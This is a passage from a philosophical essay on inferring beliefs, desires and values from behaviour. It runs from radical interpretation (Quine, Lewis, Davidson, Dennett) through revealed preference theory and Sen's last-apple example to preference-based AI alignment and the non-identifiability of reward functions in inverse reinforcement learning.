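The linguist also does more than watch. He imagines being in the speaker's situation, assumes that the speaker's mind works much like his own, and avoids translations that attribute obviously false beliefs to people. Quine saw no hope of turning this into a set of rules, since nobody can say how many strange beliefs a translator should accept to avoid a strange grammar. He wrote that a radical translator is "bound to impose about as much as he discovers". The linguist also has to test his translation manual by seeing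 whether conversations go smoothly, which the neighbour who counts visits to the grave has never tried.

### Lewis and the facts about Karl

David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) sets aside the linguist's practical difficulties by supposing that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl. These facts include how he moves, what light and sound reach him, his physical history, and what he would do if things were different. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, not how anyone might find out. He assumes that two Karls who were physically alike in every way could not differ in what they believed or wanted.

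Lewis's data include the movements of Karl's fingers but not the fact that he is signing a cheque, which is part of what we are trying to work out. The film of the boys' eyelids is a similar starting point, but Lewis's data cover everything physical. They include the friend's grin, as light reaching the winker's eyes.

To get from physics to Karl's mind, Lewis uses six principles that he takes from common sense about how beliefs, desires, meanings and behaviour normally fit together. Four of them do most of the work:

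- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by our lights, given the life he has had.
- *Rationalisation*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: he and the people he talks to try to say a sentence only when it is true, and expect this of each other.
- *Generativity*: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.

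The other two principles are that Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, and that they are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis prefers a version of charity that allows for Karl's upbringing over a cruder one that would give Karl our own opinions and tastes. The interpreter looks for a way of learning from evidence, and a set of basic values, that would have produced roughly our beliefs and desires given our history, and roughly Karl's given his. An interpreter from a town where nobody visits graves shouldn't assume that the woman secretly shares her indifference. She should ask what she would care about if she had grown up in the woman's village, with the woman's father.

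Lewis was more optimistic than Quine about how much all this would settle. He accepted that there might be several ways to analyse Karl's sentences into parts. He also accepted that where no interpretation satisfies all the principles, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, several compromises may be equally good. But he refused to believe that two really different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo and offered no argument for it.

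In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis said he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way", as though Karl were the only creature of his kind. That brings him a little closer to Taylor, who held that some meanings belong to a whole society, although Lewis was thinking more about the kind of creature Karl is than about village customs.

### Davidson's derivation

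Davidson tried to show, step by step, how an interpreter could proceed. His essay *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (1980), reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), begins with a difficulty in explaining choices. If the woman takes an umbrella to the churchyard, she may expect rain and slightly dislike getting wet, or she may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet. We observe her choice, but not the belief and desire it depends on.

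The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a way round this in the 1920s by looking for an event that the person considers as likely as not. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, but doesn't care whether heads brings tea and tails coffee or the other way round. That person must think heads and tails equally likely. We can then use bets on that event to measure how much the person wants various things, and use those measurements to work out how likely they think other events are.

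Speech presents a similar difficulty, because whether the woman accepts a sentence as true depends on both what she takes it to mean and what she believes. Davidson used the parallel with decision theory in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), and his 1980 essay combines the two problems. In experiments on choice, a researcher usually describes the options in words and assumes that people understand them as intended. Davidson drops this assumption, so the interpreter has to work out belief, desire and meaning.

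His interpreter starts out knowing only which of any two sentences in the woman's language she would rather have true. He doesn't know what either sentence means.

To get further, Davidson uses a version of decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which probabilities and desirabilities belong to the same things. Jeffrey assigned them to propositions, and Davidson assigns them to sentences. We can think of a sentence's desirability as how welcome it would be to learn that it was true. If s and t can't both be true, the desirability of "s or t" is an average of their desirabilities, weighted by how likely each one is:

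des(s or t) = w·des(s) + (1 − w)·des(t)

where w is the share of their combined probability that belongs to s, or prob(s) / [prob(s) + prob(t)].

Now let t be the negation of s. "s or not-s" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens, so it is no news at all and we can set its desirability at zero. The probabilities of s and not-s add up to 1, so w is simply prob(s), which gives

prob(s)·des(s) + (1 − prob(s))·des(not-s) = 0

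and therefore

prob(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(not-s)).

Suppose s has a desirability of 3 and not-s has a desirability of −1. Then prob(s) is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If s means that her brother is coming to visit, she would be delighted to hear that he was and only a little disappointed to hear that he wasn't, which makes sense if she hardly expected him. If the desirabilities were 3 and −3, so that the bad news would make her as unhappy as the good news would make her happy, the probability would be 0.5.

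The interpreter starts with only her rankings of sentences, not with numbers like these. If she would be equally glad to learn that either of two sentences was true, but would mind less if the first turned out to be false, she must have thought the first less likely. With enough comparisons like this, and some assumptions about how many sentences there are to compare, he can build a scale of probability and then a scale of desirability.

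The same preferences fit more than one set of scales. We can replace every desirability d by d/(1 + 0.1d), and multiply each sentence's probability by (1 + 0.1d), without changing any ranking, as long as every desirability is greater than −10. The 3 and −1 then become about 2.3 and −1.1, and the probability of the brother's visit rises from 0.25 to 0.325. Davidson thinks this looseness is appropriate, and compares the indeterminacy of interpretation to the choice between grams and ounces. That comparison seems to understate the problem here, since two interpreters could disagree about how likely she thinks the visit is, and nothing in her preferences would favour either of them.

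All of this requires the interpreter to know which sentences are negations of which. Under the formula, a sentence and its negation can't both be better than a tautology, or both worse, because the probability would then be below 0 or above 1. Davidson identifies negations by looking for this pattern in the woman's preferences.

Suppose she has a word, written "|", that joins two sentences to make a third. If it means "not both", then s|s means "not both s and s", which is not-s. The longer sentence (t|u)|((t|u)|(t|u)) is a tautology, because it denies that t|u is both true and false. So she can't prefer both s and s|s to the long sentence, and she can't prefer the long sentence to both of them.

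Davidson claims that if this holds for all sentences, and if sentences of the form s|s are not all equally desirable, the word can only mean "not both". If it meant "and", for example, s|s would mean s, and the long sentence would mean "t and u". Any s she preferred to "t and u" would break the pattern.

Logicians can define "not", "and", "or" and "if" using only "not both", so the interpreter can now identify all of these. He can find words like "all" and "some" from patterns in the sentences she accepts. Next he has to look at the world as well. If the probability she gives to a sentence goes up when the coffee is ready and down when it isn't, he can try translating it as "The coffee is ready". For words further from observation, he looks at which sentences she counts as evidence for others.

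An interpreter who got this far could probably distinguish between the three explanations of the churchyard visits. He could compare how the woman ranks "I stay at home and nobody finds out" with how she ranks "I stay at home and everyone finds out". Being found out would matter a great deal to her if she goes to protect her standing, and less if she is keeping a promise. He could also see whether she would mind staying at home if her father had released her from the promise. A year's record of her visits contains none of this, so the neighbour's failure to understand her doesn't show that behaviour in general would fail to reveal her reason.

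### Has the observer become a participant?

Davidson's essay is meant to show how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another. He said that he was not describing how people come to understand each other in real life. Even so, his interpreter needs two things that a detached observer might not have.

Davidson's theory takes as its data a person's preferences for one sentence being true rather than another. Such a preference is a complicated attitude, so Davidson admits that the theory can't be stated in purely physical terms. He still thinks the approach is worthwhile, because it starts from a single attitude that we can detect without already knowing what the person believes or means. If we were wrong about how to detect it, he expects that the results would make no sense and we would notice. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that he assumes what he set out to explain. It is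 less help to an observer who has only a record of a woman's visits to a churchyard, because the record contains no preferences between sentences, and the observer would more or less have to talk to her to collect them.

The other is a standard of rationality. The interpreter assumes that her preferences fit Jeffrey's axioms, that her beliefs are mostly consistent, and that she is mostly right about things anyone can see. If she seemed to find both a sentence and its negation unwelcome, he would have to decide whether he had misidentified the negation or she was confused. Davidson's usual defence of charity is that there is no alternative. If we didn't find a person largely reasonable, we would have no grounds for attributing any particular beliefs to them. (Learning a reward function from someone who may be irrational runs into the same problem, which there takes the form of a theorem.)

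An interpreter has to use their own standards of rationality. Davidson thinks this makes the study of thought different from physics. Outside logic and decision theory, people don't agree on what is rational, and we can't compare our standards with other people's without using our own.

Davidson is therefore close to some of the people he might seem to be arguing against. His interpreter needs the woman's reactions to sentences but doesn't have to believe what she says about herself, and none of the defenders of participants' understanding would disagree with that. The interpreter starts without the village's concepts, so he is an outsider to its practices. But he has to judge from the beginning whether her beliefs and choices are reasonable, much as Habermas's virtual participant does. Davidson makes a good case that we can learn to understand a practice without having been brought up in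 it. He doesn't show that someone could do so while taking no view about what is a good reason for what, and he didn't think anyone could.

Charity also leaves room for the interpreter and the woman to disagree about particular questions, such as whether a promise to a dead man is binding. They can't disagree about everything at once, because then he would have no grounds for thinking that her word meant "promise".

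### Is there anything left to miss?

Daniel Dennett gave another reason to think that an observer can work out an agent's beliefs and desires from its behaviour. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the *physical stance* when we use the laws of physics, the *design stance* when we assume that it will work as it was built to, as most of us do with an alarm clock, and the *intentional stance* when we treat it as a rational agent. In that last case, we work out what it ought to believe given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will do what makes sense. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just is being something whose behaviour we can predict well and extensively in this way.

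Dennett argued in 1981 that meaning is more than a convenience for observers who can't predict behaviour from physics. He imagined Martians who could predict from physics exactly how a stockbroker would move his fingers and vocal cords to order some shares. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't realise that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements. Similarly, someone who had predicted only the woman's walks to the churchyard would have no reason to expect that she might light a candle if she emigrated.

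Dennett agrees that prediction can miss something, and he thinks the remedy is to predict at the level of beliefs and desires. But two interpretations at this level might both be good. One observer might say that the woman acts out of love, and another that she acts out of duty, with each predicting most of what she does and treating the rest as noise. In a 1991 paper, Dennett accepted that two such interpretations could differ substantially and that no deeper fact about her would make one of them correct. If so, a participant who felt sure it was love would not know anything that the observers had missed.

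Dennett's argument applies only when both interpretations fit everything the woman would do or say, in any circumstances. The neighbour's tally leaves several interpretations open because he has observed so little. In most cases like his, a further observation or a conversation would settle the question, so he can't use Dennett's reply to excuse his ignorance.

A defender of participants' understanding can answer that an observer who had no idea what making amends was could watch the woman make amends without recognising it. This answer suits Taylor better than claiming that meaning is hidden behind behaviour, since he thinks that what she does next shows whether she takes her unease for guilt or for sadness.

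Davidson's coffee example is easy because his interpreter already knows what coffee is. Suppose the villagers have a word for a kind of disgrace that falls on people who neglect their dead, and the interpreter's own society has nothing like it. He may translate the word as "embarrassment" and explain the uses that don't fit by attributing odd beliefs to the villagers. The political scientists whom Taylor criticised for finding "interest aggregation" in every society were charitable in a somewhat similar way. Or the interpreter may keep revising his translation until he can use the word as the villagers do and say when they are misusing it. He then understands the practice in Winch's sense, although he learned it by observation. Winch would seem to have little reason to object, but the example doesn't seem to show that an observer can work out meaning while staying detached.

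Taylor can also answer the claim that there may be no further fact. Suppose the woman has never settled whether she visits her father out of love or duty, and nothing she would do or say favours either. Dennett would be right that there is no answer for an observer to find, but she can still ask herself the question on the way to the churchyard. If she decides it was duty, and that she has done enough, she may stop going. An observer could record the change and interpret her correctly afterwards, but to help her decide, he would have to discuss whether the promise still binds her.

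## Revealed preference and the description of options

Davidson's interpreter could find out which of two sentences the woman would rather have true. Economists usually know only what someone chose and what else that person could have had, and Samuelson hoped that this would be enough. But anyone who records a choice has to describe the options, and much of the argument about revealed preference is about how to describe them.

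### Samuelson's axiom

When Samuelson wrote in 1938, economists explained what people bought by their preferences or "utility", which most economists thought nobody could measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how Samuelson tried to do without both and derive the laws of demand from conditions on observable choices.

His main condition was the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Under this axiom, someone who chooses x when they could have had y never chooses y when they could have had x.

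Suppose the woman buys flowers and candles for her father's grave. In June a bunch of flowers costs £1 and a candle £2, and she spends £10 on two bunches and four candles. She could have had four bunches and two candles for £8, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. In November flowers cost £2 and candles £1, and she breaks the axiom by spending £10 on four bunches and two candles when her June basket would have cost only £8.

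An economist from the village wouldn't think she was confused. Everyone there covers the graves with flowers in November for All Souls' Day, so a bunch of flowers is not quite the same purchase then as it was in June. If we treat the November flowers as a different good, her choices are consistent again.

Someone could satisfy the weak axiom and still reveal a preference for x over y, y over z, and z over x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a stronger condition that excludes such cycles, and showed that anyone who meets it buys as if they were maximising a utility function. Revealed preference theory was meant to remove utility from economics, but in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to use it to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases.

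Beck distinguishes this research programme from two philosophical claims that often go with it. The first is that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and the second is that a preference, in economics, is just a pattern in someone's choices. Economists can use Afriat's methods without accepting either.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen objected to the axioms themselves in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), arguing that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

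Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss his best-known example. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket (y) or nothing (x), and she politely takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple (z), she would have taken one. If C stands for what she chooses from a set of options, then

C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

In the first case she chooses nothing when she could have had apple y. In the second she chooses apple y when she could have had nothing. This breaks the weak axiom and most other standard conditions, although her behaviour is sensible.

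Her choices look inconsistent because the record describes y as the same option both times. It is physically the same apple, but taking it is rude only when it is the last one. If we describe the options as "take one of several apples", "take nothing" and "take the last apple", both her choices are consistent with preferring them in that order.

The example presents a dilemma for anyone who wants to learn from people's choices what matters to them. If we describe the options physically, we leave out the reason for the guest's behaviour, and her good manners look like a mistake. If we include politeness in the description, the theory fits her choices, but we didn't learn about the politeness from those choices. Sen could describe the options correctly because he already knew how people behave at dinner.

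Bossert and Suzumura propose a formal solution. They add a list of forbidden choices, where each entry pairs a set of options with one that a norm rules out choosing from that set. Here the only entry is taking y when the options are x and y. The guest's choice then only has to be at least as good as every option the norm permits, so a preference for apples over nothing explains both of her choices.

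This shows that Sen's example is compatible with rational choice theory. But Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on what the list may contain, and say they aren't endorsing every norm it could express. A long enough list could forbid everything a person didn't choose, so that any behaviour would count as rational. The list is informative only if we have some other reason to believe in the norms.

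Friedrich Hayek had made a more general point in *The Facts of the Social Sciences* (1943). He argued that the objects social scientists study, such as tools, medicines and money, can't be defined by their physical properties. A coin and a banknote have little in common physically, but both are money because people treat them as money. Similarly, the definition of a tool has to mention a purpose, a person who has that purpose, and an object which that person thinks will serve it. Hayek thought we recognise such things in other people's lives because our own minds classify the world in much the same way. If he is right, a purely physical list of options would leave out much more than manners, including even the fact that two people had both paid for something.

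A defender of learning preferences from behaviour could reply that the description "the last apple in the basket" doesn't mention politeness. An observer who knew nothing about manners could count the apples, notice that the guest never takes the last one, and predict her choices perfectly.

The feature "last in the basket" accounts for the choice of apples, but not for Sen's other example, a guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. The observer could add "largest slice" to the list of features that matter, and then "only comfortable chair", but would have to watch people in each new situation first. Someone who understands politeness already knows that the same rule covers all these cases, and that it no longer applies when the host asks guests to finish the food before it spoils.

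So the dilemma is less severe than it looks, but it remains. If the guest still leaves the last apple when she is alone in the kitchen, perhaps she just expects it to be bruised. But, as with the visits to the grave, we can only use her choices to test explanations that someone has already thought of, and a list of physical facts about apples doesn't suggest that taking the last one would be rude.

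### When are two options different?

Redescribing the options can make any pattern of choices satisfy the weak axiom. If we count an apple in one basket as a different option from the same apple in every other basket, nobody ever faces the same options twice, so no two choices can conflict. We therefore need a rule for when to make such distinctions.

John Broome discusses the case of a man called Maurice in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice chooses Rome over a mountaineering trip because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses the mountains over staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but Maurice can say that turning down the mountains to stay at home is a different outcome from turning down Rome to stay at home.

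Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice therefore has a defence if avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, but he would have none if he had said that he never stays at home when the alternative begins with the letter M.

To apply this rule, we have to judge whether people's reasons are good. Habermas thought social scientists had to do that anyway, but Samuelson wanted to avoid such judgements. The rule can also make predictions worse. If a superstitious man avoids trips that begin with M, an economist forecasting his holidays should take the letter into account, whether or not it is a reason for anything.

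Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) defends a different rule, which doesn't require anyone to judge reasons. Thoma accepts "a limited mentalism", meaning that economists have to consider people's beliefs when describing the options, but nothing else in their minds. As Beck sets out her proposal, the description has to fit what the person believes about the options, provided those beliefs are consistent. It should also include any feature whose presence or absence, as the person sees it, would sometimes change what they choose, such as "last in the basket" for Sen's guest or the letter M for the superstitious man.

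Beck objects that a feature of an option changes someone's choice only because their motives respond to it. An economist who listed all the features that affect people's choices would therefore have collected information about their motives without calling it that.

He is probably right that it is the same information. But Thoma could accept this and reply that the economist still got it by observing choices and finding out about beliefs. Her first condition matters more for the question of significance. Sen's guest believes that taking the last apple would be rude, which is a belief about what the act means. If economists may use such beliefs, they can include a good deal of significance in their descriptions, but they can't claim to have got all of it from choices.

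Sen's other example involves a different sort of belief. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine changes what the guest expects the house to be like, which an economist can treat as ordinary information about consequences. The dinner guest who sees a single apple learns nothing new about apples, but the fact that it is the only one changes what she would be doing if she took it.

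*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) leaves the options as they are and describes how the person sees them. In their model, each option has many properties, but only some matter to the person in a given situation. The person's choices depend on which properties matter to them in each situation and on how they rank bundles of those properties.

One of their characters, Polite Pauline, cares about the size of a piece of fruit, but cares more about not taking the last of its kind. Faced with two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple, because she ranks "small and polite" above "big". Weak-willed William does the same until someone puts a chocolate-covered pear in the basket. The smell makes him stop caring about politeness, and he takes the banana. Neither has a consistent ranking of pieces of fruit, so the classical theory treats both as irrational.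 Dietrich and List can say that Pauline cares about how her choice relates to what is left for others, and that the smell changes what William cares about.

They reject the suggestion that we define the options as the chooser sees them, for three reasons. We don't know in advance how someone sees an option, and can at best infer it from their choices. The same person may see the same option differently in different situations. And some properties of an option depend on the other options available, since the second-largest slice of cake on one plate might be the largest on another.

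To stop their theory from explaining everything, they require that what matters to a person can differ between two situations only if the situations differ in some property on a list drawn up by the modeller. They compare drawing up this list to choosing variables for a regression, and say that including every logically possible property would be bad method. If nobody had thought to include politeness or anything that accompanies it, Pauline's choices would look puzzling, and the modeller couldn't derive the missing property from any amount of data about fruit.

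### What economists need

Gul and Pesendorfer would say that most of this is irrelevant to economics, because economists and psychologists ask different questions. They argue that economists study how people's choices combine under institutions such as markets and auctions, so they need to predict what people will choose, not what they think while choosing. If a psychologist found that shoppers don't calculate utilities, that wouldn't refute an economic model, because the model doesn't describe how shoppers decide.

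Thoma adds that making no claims about the mind has practical advantages. Economists can avoid taking sides in disputes about psychology and keep their subject separate from neuroscience, and their models also apply to people who decide in very different ways. Beck answers that we get the same advantages if we treat a preference as whatever mental state plays a certain part in producing choices, without saying how that state works. Dietrich and List have defended this view elsewhere.

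In another paper, Thoma (2021) questions whether people have the states of mind that such views require. Her example is a woman who normally drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to keep calm. To fit her choices into one consistent ranking, we would have to say that she prefers coffee on a quiet day to tea on a quiet day, and tea before a meeting to coffee before a meeting. But on a quiet day she just likes coffee, and has probably never thought any such thing.

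This is a problem for Hausman if his "total" preferences are conclusions that people consciously reach by weighing everything up. Beck thinks they needn't be conscious. Something in this woman would make her choose tea if she had a meeting, even if it is inactive today, and we can call that her preference.

Hausman's complaint that revealed preferences explain nothing is harder to answer. If "she prefers coffee" only means that she chooses coffee, her preference can't cause that choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that defenders should reject the assumption that explanations must cite causes. On the unificationist view, we explain things by showing that many of them fit a few patterns, and a utility function could do that without causing anything.

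Two patterns may fit the same record of choices but predict different choices in situations outside it. Suppose we watched the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. Beck points out that "she always prefers coffee" would accurately summarise what we saw but misdescribe what makes her choose.

Gul and Pesendorfer's approach works well when an option's price changes but its meaning stays the same. Someone who wants to know how a tax will affect car sales can probably ignore what cars mean to people, as long as the tax doesn't change that meaning. The approach runs into trouble when a policy changes the option itself. If the parish started to publish a list of who had visited the graves each Sunday, visiting would become partly a way to get on the list. The woman might find that insulting and start going on Mondays. An economist who had estimated her demand for Sunday visits from the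 distance and the bus fare would have no reason to expect this.

### Desires and their worth

Taylor raised a different difficulty, which remains even if everyone agrees on how to describe the options. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) traces it to a 1976 paper in which Taylor distinguished two ways of assessing our desires. In *weak evaluation* we ask only what we want more, or which desires we can conveniently satisfy together. In *strong evaluation* we judge the desires themselves, for example as noble or base, profound or superficial.

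Meijer illustrates this with someone on a beach who is deciding between vanilla and strawberry ice cream. Choosing vanilla doesn't make it worthier than strawberry. If a child starts drowning, the same person drops the ice cream to help, and regards saving the child as more worthwhile than eating. Someone who stops wanting vanilla can switch to strawberry and lose nothing, but someone who stopped caring whether children drowned could hardly justify it by saying they didn't feel like helping. Taylor holds that standards of worth don't depend on what we happen to want, so we can use them to criticise what we want.

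A utility function would represent both decisions in the same way, assigning a larger number to vanilla than to strawberry and a much larger number to the child than to the ice cream. This raises the question of whether a more elaborate model could show the difference between the two decisions.

We could add second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. Taylor took the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and Sen suggested in 1977 that people might rank whole sets of preferences by how moral they are. Suppose the woman goes to the grave because she is afraid of gossip, but wishes she went out of faithfulness to her father. We could say that she ranks "going out of faithfulness" above "going out of fear". This would distinguish her from a woman who is content to be afraid of gossip, which a record of visits couldn't do.

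But second-order preferences can be weak evaluations too. A man may wish he didn't like cake so much because his trousers no longer fit, or because he thinks greed is contemptible. In both cases he would rather not want the cake, but he judges the desire unworthy only in the second.

We could instead give each person several rankings, one for convenience and another for worth, and let worth come first. This captures Taylor's idea that some goals are incommensurable with our other desires, so that no amount of convenience would make up for neglecting them. The rule is too strict as it stands, since the woman doesn't think she should drag herself to the churchyard with a fever, but exceptions could probably fix this.

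It is harder to capture the thought that she might be wrong about what is worthy. She may come to think that ten years of Sundays are enough, and that her idea of faithfulness was a kind of vanity. A model could record her new ranking next to the old one, but this would show only a change of preference, like a change in taste. To show a correction, the model would have to include what she now thinks was wrong with the first ranking, which requires words like "vanity".

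Formal models may still be able to represent strong evaluation, since people who know what someone considers faithful and what she considers vain can build a model that reflects those distinctions. Taylor claims that nobody could be a full human agent without making distinctions of this kind. That is a strong claim, but the difficulty arises even if only some people make them.

### The dispute in machine learning

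AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act according to human values, which they often learn from people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "preferentist" and criticises it on several grounds, some of which closely resemble the arguments about apples.

They point out that a reward function can't easily express the woman's wish to keep her promise unless each state records that she made it. A utility function over whole histories is more flexible, since it can give a higher value to histories in which she keeps a promise she made earlier. But without further limits it is too flexible. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, one utility function gives apples a higher value than oranges, and another gives a value of one to buying exactly that sequence of fruit. Both fit the purchases, but the second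 doesn't help us predict what the person will buy next week. Bossert and Suzumura's list of norms and Broome's finely divided outcomes need limits for the same reason.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also call preference a *thin* concept, because it conveys only that one option is better than another, not how. Helpfulness and honesty are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. They argue that helpfulness can't be identified from an action alone, so a designer can't simply add it as another weighted feature of each action. To decide whether an act was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and then judge whether the act brought them closer to doing it.

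That is a good argument against short lists of simple features, but it is less convincing against features as such, since a program might learn to carry out the whole assessment and use the result as a feature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose something along these lines. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several separate concepts, weighs the results against one another where possible, and then decides. Someone choosing between a poor democracy and a rich dictatorship, for example, may be unable to weigh the results, and so unable to say that either option is better or that they are equally good.

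Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's decisions alone contain enough information for a learner to find these concepts. They suggest taking the concepts from language models, which learn how people use words such as "helpful" from large amounts of text. That would explain where the candidate descriptions come from, but the learner would no longer be learning from choices alone, because the text consists of people talking about what they and others do.

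The approach they criticise appears to be common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues scored 94 papers on value alignment against a set of questions in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026). They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. They judged the treatment of values to be thin in 66 per cent of the papers and thick, meaning that it placed values in a social context, in 3 per cent.

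The figure for preferences is fairly reliable as a description of these papers, since the raters agreed on that question about 85 per cent of the time. They agreed on whether a paper was thin or thick only 52.8 per cent of the time, so the 66 and 3 per cent figures are rough. The sample was also likely to favour papers that use preferences, because Smart and colleagues began with four well-known papers about training systems on human feedback and looked for later work, up to 2024, that cited them.

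They also argue that anyone who uses these methods is committed to viewing human values as individual, static and measurable on a single scale. Gul and Pesendorfer's defence applies here too, since an engineer can use people's comparisons to make a chatbot's answers more useful without holding any theory about what people value. One of the four starting papers, which describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, says that the procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers, and not with human values in some broader sense. Researchers who train a system on the same kind of data and then say that it has learned human values can't use this defence.

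## What observed behaviour determines about a reward function

We can say that a program has learned what a person values, and hasn't just copied her habits, only if her behaviour favours one reward function over the others. A reward function is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. Reward functions usually aren't identifiable from behaviour. Watching the person in new circumstances removes some of the ambiguity, but some would remain even with a complete record of everything she would ever do.

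### What the learner starts with

An IRL learner starts with a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability of reaching each state s′ after someone takes action a in state s. It has to find a reward function R that would produce the observed policy under its model of how the person chooses. Economists usually write the discount factor as β, but machine-learning papers use γ for the discount factor and β for how consistently someone picks the better option.

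When Ng and Russell introduced the problem, they pointed out that if we assume only that people act optimally, a reward of zero everywhere always fits their behaviour. Every course of action then earns the same total, so whatever the woman does on Sundays is optimal. The logistic rule, which allows for some randomness in choices and gave the figure of 2.2, excludes this answer because someone who got nothing from either option would visit half the time, not nine times in ten.

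It doesn't exclude *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When a person moves into a state with a high potential, the potential adds to her reward, and when she leaves, it is subtracted. After discounting, the two amounts cancel exactly. Over a whole lifetime, the only potential term left is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the state she started in. That term is the same whatever she does, so R and R′ rank all her possible policies in the same order.

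Suppose the woman walks to the churchyard and then stands at the grave for ten minutes. One reward function gives her 2.2 for standing there and nothing for setting out. If we assign the grave a potential of 2.2 and everywhere else 0, and ignore discounting over a single afternoon, the new reward function gives her 2.2 for setting out and nothing for standing there. The first function implies that she walks in order to be at the grave, while the second implies that she just likes to set out for it. We can't tell which is right from watching her Sundays, because the walk has always ended at the grave.

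The accounts would predict different behaviour if the parish locked the churchyard for repairs and she knew about it. If she values standing at the grave, she would have no reason to set out, and the logistic rule would give her an even chance of going. If she values setting out, she would still go nine times in ten. This assumes that a reward depends on the state and the action but not on where the action leads. Rawat and Rust make the general point that two reward functions can fit someone's behaviour equally well and predict different behaviour once the environment changes.

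With S states and A actions, a reward function contains S × A numbers. A policy contains only S × (A − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Behaviour therefore leaves one number per state of the reward function undetermined, which is exactly the freedom to choose a potential. Rawat and Rust give the extreme case of a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability, which fits any behaviour perfectly but only restates it on a logarithmic scale.

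### Nine Sundays in ten

Shaping doesn't arise for a single choice with no later consequences, so the simplest version of the churchyard case leaves it out. Under the logistic rule,

P(visit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_visit − r_stay)))

so the earlier figure of 2.2, for nine visits in ten, is really a product:

β(r_visit − r_stay) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

The neighbour's tally gives only an estimate of the 0.9. If she went on 47 Sundays out of 52, the 2.2 could easily be anything from about 1.3 to 3.2. More years of counting would narrow that range, but even an exact figure would determine only the product of β and the difference in reward.

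She would behave the same way if β were 10 and the difference 0.22, meaning she hardly cares whether she goes but acts very consistently on her slight preference, or if β were 0.1 and the difference 22, meaning she badly wants to go but is very bad at acting on it. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change her behaviour either, so we can't tell from it whether she likes visiting or only dislikes staying at home. Reversing both signs, with β at −1 and a difference of −2.2, also keeps the product at 2.2, but now she would much rather stay at home and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.

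Now suppose that the learner has two features, one for grief and one for her promise, and gives each a weight. Both features are present when she visits and absent when she stays at home. If β is 1, then

w_grief + w_promise = 2.2

and every pair of weights that adds up to 2.2 fits equally well. She may be all grief or all promise. She may also have a weight of 10 on grief and −7.8 on the promise, and resent having been made to give it.

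To separate the weights, we need a situation where one feature is present without the other. If she found a letter in which her father released her from the promise, only grief would be left. If she had made the same promise to a great-aunt whom she couldn't stand, there would be a promise and no grief. The logistic rule predicts how often she would visit in each case:

| Weight on grief | Weight on promise | Ordinary Sunday | After the letter | The great-aunt's grave |
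|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 75% | 75% |

In principle, behaviour could answer the question, but real events seldom change only one feature at a time. A letter from her dead father might bring the grief back, and then both features would have changed at once.

It has no such answer if the learner lacks one of the features. Suppose its only feature is "at the grave", and she visits nine times in ten before the letter and five times in ten afterwards. To the learner these are all the same kind of Sunday. After equal numbers of each, it finds that she goes seven times in ten and puts the difference at ln(7/3), or about 0.85, which was never true of her. More Sundays of both kinds would only make it more certain of the 0.85. A person looking through the dates might notice that something had happened in March, but the learner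 has no way to represent it. (Sen and Broome's arguments about how to describe options apply to features too.)

### Telling wants from mistakes

Assuming that β is positive rules out the reversed signs. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that nobody can learn from behaviour whether β is positive.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, laziness and bias. The paper also assumes that the learner knows the person's policy perfectly, so it can predict everything she does and has nothing left to observe. The learner only has to split the policy into what she wants and how she goes about getting it.

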